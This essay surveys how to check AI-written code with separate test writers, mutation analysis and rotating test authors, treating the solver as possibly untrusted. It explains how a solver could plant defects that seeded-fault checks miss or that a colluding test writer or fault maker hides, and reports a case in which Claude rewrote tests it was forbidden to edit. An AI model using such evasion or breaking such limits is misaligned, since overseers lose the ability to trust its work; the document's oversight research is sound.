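Suppose a solution passes 60 percent of the stored tests and 40 percent of five new ones, four of which are valid. The solver earns 0.5 and the test writer earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If all five new tests had been valid but so easy that the solution passed them all, the test writer would have earned 0.65. The difference is small, but training still favours the harder suite because it compares the suites with each other.

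The test writer can see the solver's code, but its reward falls when the solver succeeds, so it has an incentive to look for weak points rather than write easy tests. One problem was to find every unique set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The solver's code sometimes returned duplicate sets, but it passed both the dataset's tests and those the test writer produced before training. After training, the test writer tried lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the fault.

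### What Code-A1 achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. They used the benchmarks' own tests, so the scores don't depend on the test writer used to train the solver. The table gives the average over the three benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on the dataset's tests | One model in both roles, code hidden | Code-A1 |
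|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 did slightly better than training on the dataset's tests at every size, but by at most one percentage point, which could partly be chance variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset's tests as human-annotated, but the title of the paper that introduced KodCode calls the dataset synthetic, so people may not have written all of the tests. The results show that generated tests can replace this dataset's tests, but not that they can replace careful human work.

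The two models don't have to keep training together. The researchers trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter solver on a fixed set of tests from the trained test writer, and it scored 56.8 percent, almost as much as the solver from the full system.

The Mistake Book also helped. Without it, the smallest solver scored 55.8 percent instead of 57.0, apparently because it repeated mistakes it had learned to avoid.

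### Whether separation explains the gain

When Wang and colleagues hid the code from Code-A1's test writer, the smallest solver scored 55.0 percent, slightly below the 55.9 percent for a single model that wrote both solutions and tests. The benefit of separate models therefore seems to come from showing the code to a test writer whose reward depends on finding faults in it.

This differs from the finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that test writers catch fewer faults after reading faulty code. Their models weren't trained to avoid this problem, and no reference solution corrected the expected answers in their tests. Code-A1 corrected expected answers during training, so a test with a revealing input but a wrong expected answer could still expose a fault. An overseer who uses the trained test writer on new work won't have that correction.

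Separation also did little to improve the tests. On UnLeakedTestBench, a benchmark for test writing, Wang and colleagues calculated a score by multiplying the share of valid tests by the mutation score. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Code-A1 scored 19.7 and a single model in both roles scored 19.5. When they sampled five tests, Code-A1's tests were more often valid at every model size but had a slightly lower mutation score.

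No solver in this experiment tried to hide a defect. Training with opposing rewards gives a test writer practice at finding faults, but it doesn't show what the test writer would do if it had a reason to let one through. Both models also started from the same model, so they could still share blind spots or, as discussed earlier, cooperate without communicating.

### Other ways to prevent collapse

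*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both solutions and tests. CURE scores solutions only on trusted tests from the dataset, so the model can't increase its reward for solutions by writing easy tests. When writing tests, the model is given only the task description.

CURE treats a solution as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. A generated test that accepts every correct solution earns one point for each incorrect solution it rejects. A test that rejects any correct solution loses one point for each incorrect solution it accepts. Suppose the model has written ten correct and six incorrect solutions. A test that accepts all ten correct ones and rejects four of the incorrect ones earns four points. A test that accepts all sixteen solutions, or rejects all sixteen, earns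 nothing.

The CURE paper also tested a simpler reward, which gave a test one point if every correct solution passed it. Incorrect solutions then passed 42.2 percent of the valid tests, compared with 36.5 percent under the full reward. This is direct evidence that rewarding validity alone produces weaker tests, but the same model wrote both the solutions and the tests under each reward, so the weakness came from the reward.

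With the full reward, CURE raised the share of valid tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points across two model sizes and five benchmarks. One model can therefore learn to write both solutions and tests without collapse if its solutions are scored with trusted tests.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TCS, which goes further and shows the code to the test writer even though one model has both roles. It too scores solutions only on the dataset's tests. On TACO, a set of programming-contest problems, TCS raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of correct programs from 14.4 to 24.1 percent. Letting the test writer see the code can therefore be safe even without separate models.

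UTRL, introduced in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025), uses two models, a solver and a test writer. It rewards the test writer for the share of solutions that at least one of its valid tests rejects, and for the share of its tests that are valid. The test writer could score well on validity by submitting a single trivial test, so UTRL sets a minimum number of tests, τ, and divides the number of valid tests by τ if the suite is smaller. If τ were 10, a single valid test would get a validity score of 0.1 instead of 1.

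The UTRL solver wrote correct programs for 15.3 percent of 945 contest problems, compared with 15.9 percent for a solver trained on the dataset's tests and under 12 percent for one trained on tests from GPT-4o.

| System | Models trained | Test writer sees the code | What scores the solver in training | What checks the generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Two | Yes | Generated tests, with corrected answers | Reference solution |
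| UTRL | Two | No | Valid generated tests | Reference solution |
| CURE | One | No | The dataset's tests | Solutions that pass the dataset's tests |
| TCS | One | Yes | The dataset's tests | Reference solution |

All four systems' gains in programming were measured with tests from outside benchmarks. CURE's developers stress that it needs no reference solutions, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that CURE uses trusted tests instead. ExecCritic's two models were also trained separately.

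Lee and colleagues provide the closest comparison of separate and joint training. They used UTRL to train the same base model as CURE on the same problems, then used each system's tests to choose the best of 32 programs. With programs from one solver, UTRL's tests picked a correct program on 14.1 percent of problems and CURE's on 9.7 percent. However, UTRL also used a different reward, had reference solutions and learned to write whole suites instead of single tests, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, came from separation.

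### Tests that no correct program can pass

A test writer rewarded only when solutions fail can easily succeed by writing tests that require the wrong answer. For example, a test could require the payment service to charge a customer three times, and every correct program would fail it. A solver scored on such tests would learn either nothing or the wrong behaviour.

Code-A1 corrects expected answers, which keeps these tests away from the solver. But when Wang and colleagues set α to 0, so that validity was not rewarded, training became unstable and the smallest test writer's combined score fell from 7.1 to 3.9, close to its level before training. When they set α to 1, so that only validity was rewarded, the tests became trivial. In another variant, the test writer supplied only inputs and the reference solution supplied all the answers. The solver did almost as well as without this change,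 but when the test writer later had to supply the answers itself, only 11 percent of its tests were valid, a lower share than before training.

TCS deals with the two dangers one at a time. It first rewards any test that the reference solution passes, unless the test copies an example from the question. Once about three quarters of the tests are valid, it rewards a test only if the reference solution passes it and a particular incorrect program fails it. Xu and colleagues found that a small model trained on the second reward from the start received almost no reward for long periods, because it could rarely meet both conditions.

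*ATGen* (2025), which trains a test writer against faulty programs from a separate model, also uses a reference solution to check the tests' expected answers. A similar danger exists when one model plants bugs and then repairs them. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that rewards based only on unit tests can lead the model to plant unrealistic bugs.

These checks are only as good as the reference solution. If the reference charges twice after a timeout, the checks will reject the test that exposes the fault. If it makes an arbitrary choice the specification leaves open, training may reward tests that require that choice and reject other correct programs.

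### When no reference exists

A test writer needs the reference only during training. In the CURE experiments, a 14-billion-parameter solver trained with tests from the trained 4-billion-parameter test writer improved by an amount comparable to training with trusted tests. Overseers could therefore train a test writer on old problems and use it on new ones, though its accuracy may fall if the new problems are very different.

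*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains without references from the start. One model writes many solutions and many tests, and the system runs every solution on every test. It then selects a group of solutions that behave consistently and treats them as correct. Solutions earn a reward for being in the group, and tests earn one for accepting a member of it.

A test that always passes would satisfy this rule, so ZeroCoder also rewards each test based on the share of the accepted solution's mutants it rejects. This discourages empty tests, but it can't correct a mistake that most solutions share. If most versions of the payment service stored the key too late, a test that expected two charges after a timeout could receive the full reward.

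Fan and colleagues also found that a fixed rule for selecting the group became less reliable as the model changed during training. Readjusting the rule using as few as ten problems with known answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's relative improvement in programming from 14.5 to 21.6 percent.

*ACE* (2026) has its adversary write only test inputs and scores them by what happens when the code runs. This avoids wrong expected answers and can reveal crashes, but it may miss bugs that cause no error, such as a service charging a customer twice. Asking another model to judge the result may not help much. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites work in which answers that fooled one model judge also fooled judges from other model families.

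Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, measured how badly training can fail when nothing outside the model checks it. Their model invented short Python programs and predicted their output, which is a different task from writing tests. In some runs, it earned a reward when its 16 answers agreed, whether or not they were right. When the system admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14 to 67 percent. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent, and after about 200 steps the answers nearly always agreed but were almost all wrong.

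Even rewards based on the true output failed without the filter, because the model started generating programs whose output varied from run to run. For test writing, the equivalent filter would remove flaky tests, but it couldn't detect stable tests that expect the wrong answer.

The failure can also stay hidden at first. When Pu and colleagues let through 5 percent of the programs that the filter should have blocked, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate problems collapsed only when they let through around 40 percent. Anyone training a solver and test writer without references should therefore keep some problems with known answers and compare the rewards with the true results throughout training.

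## Seeded-fault studies of what a test suite misses

A separate test writer needs checking too, whether it is a person, a trusted model or a model trained for the job. One way is to put faults into a program on purpose and count how many the tests detect.

### Mutation analysis in five lines

*Lecture 2*, a set of university notes on software testing, explains the method with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

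```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
        return a;
    return b;
}
```

Mutation analysis makes one small change to a program at a time and runs the tests on each changed version, or mutant. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails.

| Change to the function | Result of `min(2, 1)` | Result of `min(1, 2)` |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | 2 | 2 |
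| It always returns `b` | 1 | 2 |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | 1 | 1 |

If the only test expects `min(2, 1)` to return 1, it catches the first mutant but misses the second. Adding a test that expects `min(1, 2)` to return 1 catches the second. No test can catch the third, because the change matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then either answer is right. A mutant like this is called an equivalent mutant. If we exclude it, the mutation score is 50 percent with the first test alone and 100 percent with both.

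Coverage would not show this difference in strength. Two tests could call the function with both pairs of numbers and check only that the result is one of the inputs. They would run every line but have a mutation score of zero.

No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant. Researchers can leave them in and treat the score as a minimum, ask a person or model to remove them, or use only faults that some trusted test already catches.

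Mutants, which are small changes made to a program, are useful substitutes for real faults only if tests that catch one kind tend to catch the other. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls a related assumption the coupling effect: tests that detect simple faults will probably detect complex ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect. But *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why, and found that only about 10 percent of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. About half of the real faults had a strongly coupled mutant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few mistakes in algorithms.

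### Valid suites that miss half the faults

*TestSuiteBench* measured how well coding agents test whole programs from only a specification. It covers 165 open-source command-line programs, mostly in Rust, Go, C and C++. The median program has a specification of about 5,600 words and 679 reference tests.

The researchers selected up to six reference tests for each section of a specification and had GPT-5.6 Sol change the program to break the rule behind each test while leaving everything else working. They kept the most narrowly targeted faults, had Sol refine them, and dropped any that the chosen test didn't catch. This left 12,130 faults, an average of 74 per program. About 73 percent made exactly one reference test fail. None of the faulty programs is equivalent to the original, because each one makes at least one reference test fail.

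The table shows results for six agents. A test counted as valid if it passed on the reference program, and only valid tests could earn credit for catching faults. The last column shows how well each agent did when it wrote the program instead of the tests.

| Agent's model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Reference tests passed by its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
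| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

In the suites from the first four models, 88 to 96 percent of the tests were valid, but the suites caught only 38 to 56 percent of the faults.

A valid but weak suite looks reassuring because its missing tests produce no failures, whereas someone can notice an invalid test when it fails on correct code. If a program had one of these narrow faults, typically 678 of the 679 tests in a reference suite would pass and one would fail. If a generated suite lacked that one test, all its tests would pass, and an overseer might take hundreds of passes as a sign of careful checking.

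Letting Sol also run the correct program raised its share of valid tests from 94.4 to 98.4 percent, but its mutation score only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent, so unclear specifications don't explain the low scores. Many gaps came from trying too few inputs or checking the output too loosely. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep should accept several files at once, and one fault made it ignore the second. Sol's test missed this fault because it supplied only one file. Another fault produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed.

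Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased its mutation score from 31.3 to 46.5 percent, at about five times the cost.

Adding test writers helped less. Opus's tests alone caught 54 percent of all the faults, and adding tests from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59 percent. All three missed the other 41 percent, compared with about 18 percent expected if they had missed faults independently at their average rates. This is more direct evidence of shared blind spots in testing than the earlier comparisons of two solutions, although some of the overlap reflects how narrow many of the faults were.

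That narrowness probably also makes the scores lower than they would be for ordinary faults, which often break several things at once. Sol both made faults and wrote tests, and the study doesn't show whether this helped or hurt its score. On the other hand, the specifications were unusually detailed. When Sol worked from the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, its mutation score fell from 25.5 to 4.0 percent.

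### A critic that works on the gaps

Mutation analysis can also help repair a weak suite, because each uncaught mutant points to a specific gap. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how much this helps. One model, the tester, writes an initial suite for a Python module. A program then makes mutants by fixed rules and lists those the tests miss. A second model, the critic, sees each missed change and writes tests to catch it. The process stops after four rounds, or after two in a row that catch nothing new.

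Each new test must pass twice on the original module before it counts. The test results alone determine whether it catches a mutant, so a false report from either model cannot make a gap count as closed.

Claude Sonnet 5 was always the tester, and the critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Otterson published the hypotheses and analysis method before the paid runs. The first analysis strongly favoured the OpenAI critic (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but nearly all of that difference came from a fault in the measuring software. The software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens, rejected the incomplete tests and recorded that the critic had caught nothing. Claude wrote much longer replies than the OpenAI model, so the limit affected only Claude's results.

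A review of the finished analysis found the problem. After Otterson corrected it and reran the affected parts where possible, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.0625). Other errors could have caused a crash to be recorded as a suite that caught no faults, or left new tests out of the run. Errors like these can make a good test writer look bad to anyone who uses mutation scores to choose one.

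The first experiment also had a design flaw. Each arrangement started with a newly written suite, and some of these suites were much stronger than others purely by chance. On one module, five initial suites caught between 29 and 45 of the same 69 mutants. Otterson therefore ran a second experiment in which both critics started from identical suites, five for each of four modules.

In this experiment, the Claude critic caught an average of 78.3 percent of the mutants that the initial suites had missed (95 percent interval, 59.2 to 93.5 percent). Averages for individual modules ranged from 50 to 99 percent. The experiment covered only four modules, two of them from Otterson's own projects, so even this wide interval is only a rough guide. Otterson didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the true catch rates may be somewhat higher. But the critic saw the faults it was scored on, so the result doesn't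 show how many unfamiliar faults its tests would catch.

The OpenAI critic caught 17.8 percentage points more of the mutants on average, with an interval from 3.9 to 34.7. More than half of the extra mutants came from a single run in which Claude's replies again failed, once because of formatting and once because of a new 32,000-token limit. Without that run, the difference was 12.9 points. Otterson treats this comparison as a pilot and doesn't attribute the difference to the change of provider.

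Results from one module still show why a second critic can be useful. Claude caught exactly five of the ten remaining mutants in every run, while the OpenAI critic caught all ten in four of the five runs. An overseer who relied on Claude alone might have concluded that the other five were equivalent mutants, which no test can catch, and left five real gaps in the test suite.

### Mutation testing at Meta

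Meta has used a similar method on its own products. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that starts from a written description of a concern, such as a past privacy bug. ACH used Llama 3.1 70B to seed similar faults in existing code, check whether each one changed the program's behaviour, and write tests to catch those that existing tests missed.

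In late 2024, Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) from Meta's apps and devices. The existing tests missed 9,095 of the mutants (deliberately altered copies of the code). ACH classified 4,660 of these as changing the code's behavior and produced 571 tests from them. Nearly half of the tests ran no new lines of code, so selecting tests by coverage would have discarded them.

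In a hand-checked sample of 381 mutants, 93 differed from the original only in an added comment, such as a note that the code had a bug. These comments could mislead the model that looked for equivalent mutants. Removing them and discarding mutants identical to the original raised the share of equivalent mutants the system found from 47 to 96 percent. An untrusted solver could add such comments on purpose.

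Engineers accepted 140 of 191 tests (73 percent), with rates of 90 percent for Messenger and 56 percent for WhatsApp. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams may have had different standards. The engineers judged 36 percent of the tests relevant to privacy, the concern ACH was meant to address. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), engineers were more likely to accept an irrelevant test if it increased coverage. The acceptance rate therefore measures how useful engineers found the tests, not how many real faults the tests would catch. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) describes plans to extend ACH to other concerns and programming languages.

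ACH's tests must pass on the current code, so they protect existing behaviour from later changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for faults in changes that engineers have just submitted. Its system infers what a change is meant to do and how it might go wrong. It seeds those mistakes in the old version, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the new version.

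At least one of these tests failed on 7.9 percent of the changes, compared with 1.6 percent for ACH's tests. Most changes contain no fault, and many failures reflect an intended change in behaviour, so these percentages are not catch rates. Becker and colleagues asked 41 engineers whether a flagged change was intended. Eight of the cases were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes, so false alarms delayed correct work only slightly.

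### What seeded faults reveal about deliberate gaps

A low mutation score shows that a test suite is thin, whether the test writer was careless, lacked the ability or was protecting the solver. The overseer doesn't need to know which, since the remedy in each case is to add the missing tests or replace the test writer.

A high score is much weaker evidence, because it is an average over the seeded faults and a solver that can read the tests needs only one gap. The best suites in TestSuiteBench missed about 33 of 74 faults per program, which would leave such a solver many gaps. The score also covers only the kinds of fault that someone seeded. Meta (2025) likewise limits its assurance for ACH to "the kind of faults described".

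Suppose the specification for the payment service also requires it to refuse a request that reuses an idempotency key with a different amount, but the solver leaves this check out. If a shop reuses the key from a 40-euro payment for a 60-euro order, it receives the old success message and ships the goods without being paid for them. Mutation analysis can alter or delete only existing code, and no line in this program compares the two amounts, so no mutant can break that comparison. The tests could therefore catch every mutant without ever reusing a key with a different amount.

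A good test for the rule would fail on the solver's unchanged program. Otterson's loop and ACH would both discard that test because both treat the existing program as correct. For newly written code, discarding the test can hide a deliberate omission.

An overseer with a complete reference program could delete the check and see whether any test failed. TestSuiteBench seeded its faults in reference programs, as Sion and April did with their 46, but new software rarely has a reference program. Even with reference programs, TestSuiteBench targets only a sample of each program's requirements, so gaps in testing the others don't lower the score. For new software, the overseer also needs to compare the tests with a list of requirements that the solver didn't write.

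The overseer also has to trust whoever chooses the faults, because an ally of the solver could seed only faults that the tests already catch and report a perfect score. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) shows how much the choice of faults can affect the score. Several models each tried to seed one fault in each of 164 short programs. When the models couldn't see the existing tests, the tests caught between 112 and 143 of each model's faults. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could see the tests, they caught only 4 of its faults and missed 144.

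An overseer looking for gaps should therefore choose a fault maker with no reason to protect the solver, and let it read the tests. The list of uncaught faults must stay hidden from the solver, because it shows which defects would pass. Generating faults by fixed rules, as in Otterson's study, removes the need to trust a fault maker. But a solver that knows the rules can choose a defect they don't produce, such as leaving out the check on the amount.

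## Rotating who writes the tests

If one author writes the tests for every task, whatever that author tends to miss goes untested every time. Overseers can instead spread the work over several authors, who might be different models, people or both. There are three ways to do this:

- The authors take turns, one testing the first task, another the second, and so on.
- Overseers draw an author by lot for each task and don't tell the solver who it is.
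- A later author writes new tests for work that an earlier author has already tested.

### Taking turns

Suppose authors A, B and C can test 30 versions of the payment service, and the solver makes the timeout mistake in all 30. A never tests for timeouts, while B and C always do. If overseers pick one author at random to test every version, there is a one-in-three chance that all 30 pass, and otherwise none do, so 10 pass on average. If the authors take turns, exactly 10 pass, so the average is the same.

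Taking turns breaks up the long run of misses. The mistake can get past A, but B or C will catch it in the next version. Overseers can then recheck the version that A tested and add the timeout test to every later suite. If they do, at most one faulty version passes. If each author's tests apply only to that author's own tasks, A will keep missing the fault in every third version.

Rotation uses the weakest author as often as the best. If three authors miss 10, 20 and 30 percent of faults, rotating equally among them misses 20 percent on average, twice as many as always using the best one. Rotation therefore makes most sense when overseers don't know who is best, or when the best author differs by type of fault.

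### Drawing the author by lot

A solver that can predict who will write the tests can save a defect for the author most likely to miss it. Suppose author A would miss a particular defect with probability 0.9, and authors B and C would each miss it with probability 0.1. If the authors take turns, the solver can plant the defect on A's turn and succeed 90 percent of the time. If overseers choose the author at random and keep the choice secret, the solver's chance of success falls to (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 37 percent. Its chance of succeeding on three separate tasks falls from 73 to 5 percent.

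Choosing the test author by lot catches the same share of honest mistakes, on average, as taking turns. Against a solver that chooses its defect, it helps only to the extent that the authors miss different defects. If each author misses another defect half the time, the solver will switch to that one and succeed 50 percent of the time. If all three authors miss some defect 90 percent of the time, choosing by lot doesn't help.

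The result of the random draw also has to stay secret from the solver. A solver that receives test results while it works might recognise an author from the kinds of failure reported. Overseers can prevent this by drawing the author of the final tests only after the solver has submitted its work. A purely random draw can still pick the same author several times in a row. Shuffling the authors within each group of three tasks limits these runs, but it makes the last author in each group predictable.

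### Retesting by later authors

Only retesting applies more than one author's tests to the same piece of work. If three authors each have a 0.2 probability of missing a given fault, and their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008.

Now suppose that half of the 0.2 comes from a blind spot common to all the authors. With probability 0.1, the fault falls in the blind spot and everyone misses it. Otherwise, each author misses it independently with some probability *q*. Each author's total must still be 0.2, so 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, which makes *q* one ninth. The chance that all three miss the fault is then:

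0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

This is more than twelve times the figure for independent authors.

| Number of authors | All miss the fault, independent | All miss the fault, half shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

With the shared blind spot, the second author brings nearly all the improvement that extra authors can, and no number of further authors can reduce the chance of missing a fault below 0.1. A third author would catch 80 percent of faults working alone, but only about 9 percent of those the first two missed. A retest that finds nothing new may therefore mean that the work is sound or that the authors share a blind spot. A shared blind spot is a real possibility, since the three models' suites in TestSuiteBench missed many of the same faults.

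Each retest can also reject correct work. If each suite independently rejects 5 percent of correct solutions, three suites together reject about 14 percent. Retesting after release avoids holding up the work, but a fault may do harm before anyone finds it. Overseers could limit the burden of retesting by retesting only a random sample and any work whose failure would be especially damaging.

Retesting can also use models that did not exist when the solver did its work, which helps against a deliberate defect because the solver could not have studied how they write tests. But untrusted instances of one model might all deliberately leave the same gap in their tests, in which case adding more of them would not help.

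### Two models that swap roles

No published experiment seems to have rotated the test writer among AI systems, either in turn or at random. In the closest comparison, from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had two models each take both roles, but each model kept the same role throughout a run. They used 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method of calculating how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. They had already found that single agents often submitted wrong programs that passed the agents' own checks. Model judges found that in 71 of 249 such cases, the agent's tests shared an error or unchecked assumption with its code.

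They therefore paired Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. The test writer worked from the specification and could run the solver's compiled program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent written feedback with the names of failed tests, and decided when to submit. Each pairing made five attempts at each task, 85 in all. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed.

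| Solver | Test writer | Correct programs, of 85 | Three attempts all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | None | 70 | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | None | 74 | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 84.7% |

Alternating between the two pairings should give about 77 correct programs, fewer than the better pairing and more than the worse one. The difference of four programs between the pairings could easily be chance. The better pairing would also have been hard to predict. The pairing with Fable as test writer did slightly better, even though in a separate trial of test writing, 49.9 percent of Fable's tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6 percent of Astra's.

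The pairs did better than either model's single response, but they could also run code and revise it many times. Hamdi and colleagues did not give a single agent the same budget, so separation may account for little of the gain. One run shows the value of keeping old tests while adding new ones. Fable's program failed seven of Astra's first 15 tests, and a correction reduced the failures to four. New tests then exposed another error, and the final program passed all 27 tests.

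### What happens when companies change auditors

The largest body of evidence on rotation comes from audits of companies' accounts. US law requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. A new partner did not approve the earlier procedures and has no long relationship with the company to protect, but also knows less about it.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, examined more than 3,300 clients of six large US audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of lead partner. On most measures, audit quality did not depend on how long the partner had served. But companies announced corrections to past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, possibly because new partners noticed old errors. Audit hours rose sharply in the first year. The extra work may have made up for the new partner's unfamiliarity,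 and five years may be too short for quality to decline much.

Changing the whole audit firm had mixed results. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, but regulators were also more likely to find deficiencies in the new firms' audits. Such changes occurred in only 2.3 percent of the yearly records, and they were not random, since a company in trouble may be more likely to change its auditor.

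Studies of rules that force companies to change audit firms also have mixed results. The international study *Mandatory Audit Rotation* found less manipulation of reported profits after countries adopted such rules, but lower audit quality in the years just before and after each change of firm. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) reports European evidence in favour of changing firms. According to Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation*, a 2003 US government study concluded that compulsory changes might be inefficient because of the costs and the loss of knowledge.

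A study by Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang, described in CPA Practice Advisor (2018), measured how long errors stayed in companies' accounts. The longer a company had kept its audit firm, the longer errors tended to last, though the association disappeared after about ten years. Changing partners within the firm did not remove the effect. Partners in one firm presumably share methods and training, so the result is a warning against rotating test authors who are too alike.

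These studies use historical records, in which companies that keep an auditor may differ from those that don't. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment. Participants played an auditor and a manager in anonymous pairs, and the researchers randomly assigned them to rotate or stay together. The manager chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could lie about the choice, while the auditor chose a cheap or an expensive check. Aggressive reporting paid off only if the auditor chose the cheap check.

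Auditors in long relationships became too trusting when they assessed how likely the manager's claims were to be true, and rotation helped. But when auditors assessed the risk that the claims were false, the rotating auditors were the ones who trusted too much. Bowlin and colleagues suggest that asking auditors to look for false claims may be a cheaper remedy than rotation. This is the only one of these studies in which one side could choose to deceive a checker under controlled conditions, so it comes closest to the case of a deliberate gap. The result suggests asking every test writer in AI oversight to look for faults, whether or not the author rotates.

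The evidence from auditing applies only partly to AI. Auditors depend on their clients for fees and get to know them over years. A new instance of a model has no such relationship, and it starts every task unfamiliar with the work unless someone gives it notes. Most importantly, a new audit partner is a different person, but a new instance of the same model has the same training, so replacing one instance with another is more like bringing back the same auditor with no memory of last year. Rotating among models from different developers is closer to changing audit firms, and it may bring the same initial unfamiliarity.

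### Programmers who take turns

Some human programmers already take turns writing tests and code. In ping-pong programming, one partner writes a failing test, and the other writes the code that makes it pass and then writes the next test. The aim is to stop either partner from becoming passive. Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary* traces the practice to an anonymous article from 2003.

It is less clear that switching roles itself improves the software. *Is AI the better programming partner?* (2023), which compares human pairs with people who program alongside an AI, notes that regular switching is meant to keep both partners engaged and give the one typing a break. But it cites researchers who attribute the success of pairs to communication, because they found that both partners thought about the program at much the same level.

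In the experiment reported in *Collaborative-Adversarial Pair (CAP) Programming* (Swamidurai, 2010), partners designed a program together, split up so that one wrote tests and the other wrote code, and rejoined to run the tests. The experiment randomly assigned 42 students to work alone, in ordinary pairs or in these split pairs, in the ratio 1:2:2, and gave them three programming tasks. The results favoured the split pairs, while ordinary pairs showed no general advantage in time or quality. However, each arrangement had only about eight individuals or pairs, and the experiment tested splitting the work, not taking turns writing the tests.

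If human pairs succeed because they communicate, much of the benefit may disappear when overseers keep a solver and a test writer apart. Swapping roles between two instances of one model also can't fill a gap that the model has in either role, because the instances, unlike two people, have the same knowledge.

### Keeping the roles apart

Rotation works only if each agent stays in its current role. *Building With Two LLM Agents in Deliberately Separated Roles* (2026), one developer's account of one project, shows how a fixed division can break down. Claude wrote the code for a document-search system, and OpenAI's Codex wrote the tests and reviewed the work. In the first five stages, Codex reported 22 problems, ten of them serious enough to block a release.

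In one review, Codex asked for a function to raise an error instead of returning a status. Codex's earlier tests checked for the status, so Claude could not make the change without failing them. Claude rewrote three tests and added one, although the rules forbade it from editing tests. The developer happened to be watching and stopped it. Codex then reviewed the edits and judged the new tests stronger than its own, but nothing in the workflow had detected the breach.

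The developer spent about two hours on each stage settling disputes and approving changes, and several stages took more than a few hours of repeated review and repair. Claude used about six million tokens, and Codex reached its weekly usage limit at least once. These figures come from a single project with no comparison, so they are a better guide to what kinds of resources to expect to use than to how much.

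A rule in the instructions was evidently not enough. Read-only permissions on the test files would have stopped the edit and forced Claude to ask for a change. UT Austin's teaching slides *Models should verify each other* describe a stricter arrangement for reviews, in which Claude and Codex review each other's changes. The reviewer can read the code but not edit it, and a person settles any serious disagreement that remains after a fixed number of rounds. The agent that makes the change still writes the tests, so only the reviewer's role is separate.

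Rotation makes this harder, because the permissions must change with every handover. Old tests also cause difficulty, because a model that wrote last week's tests and becomes this week's solver may learn from shared records what those tests check and omit. In the developer's project, both agents read the same log of decisions and failures. Overseers who rotate the models would need to start a fresh instance for each role and keep the test writers' notes out of any record the solver can read.
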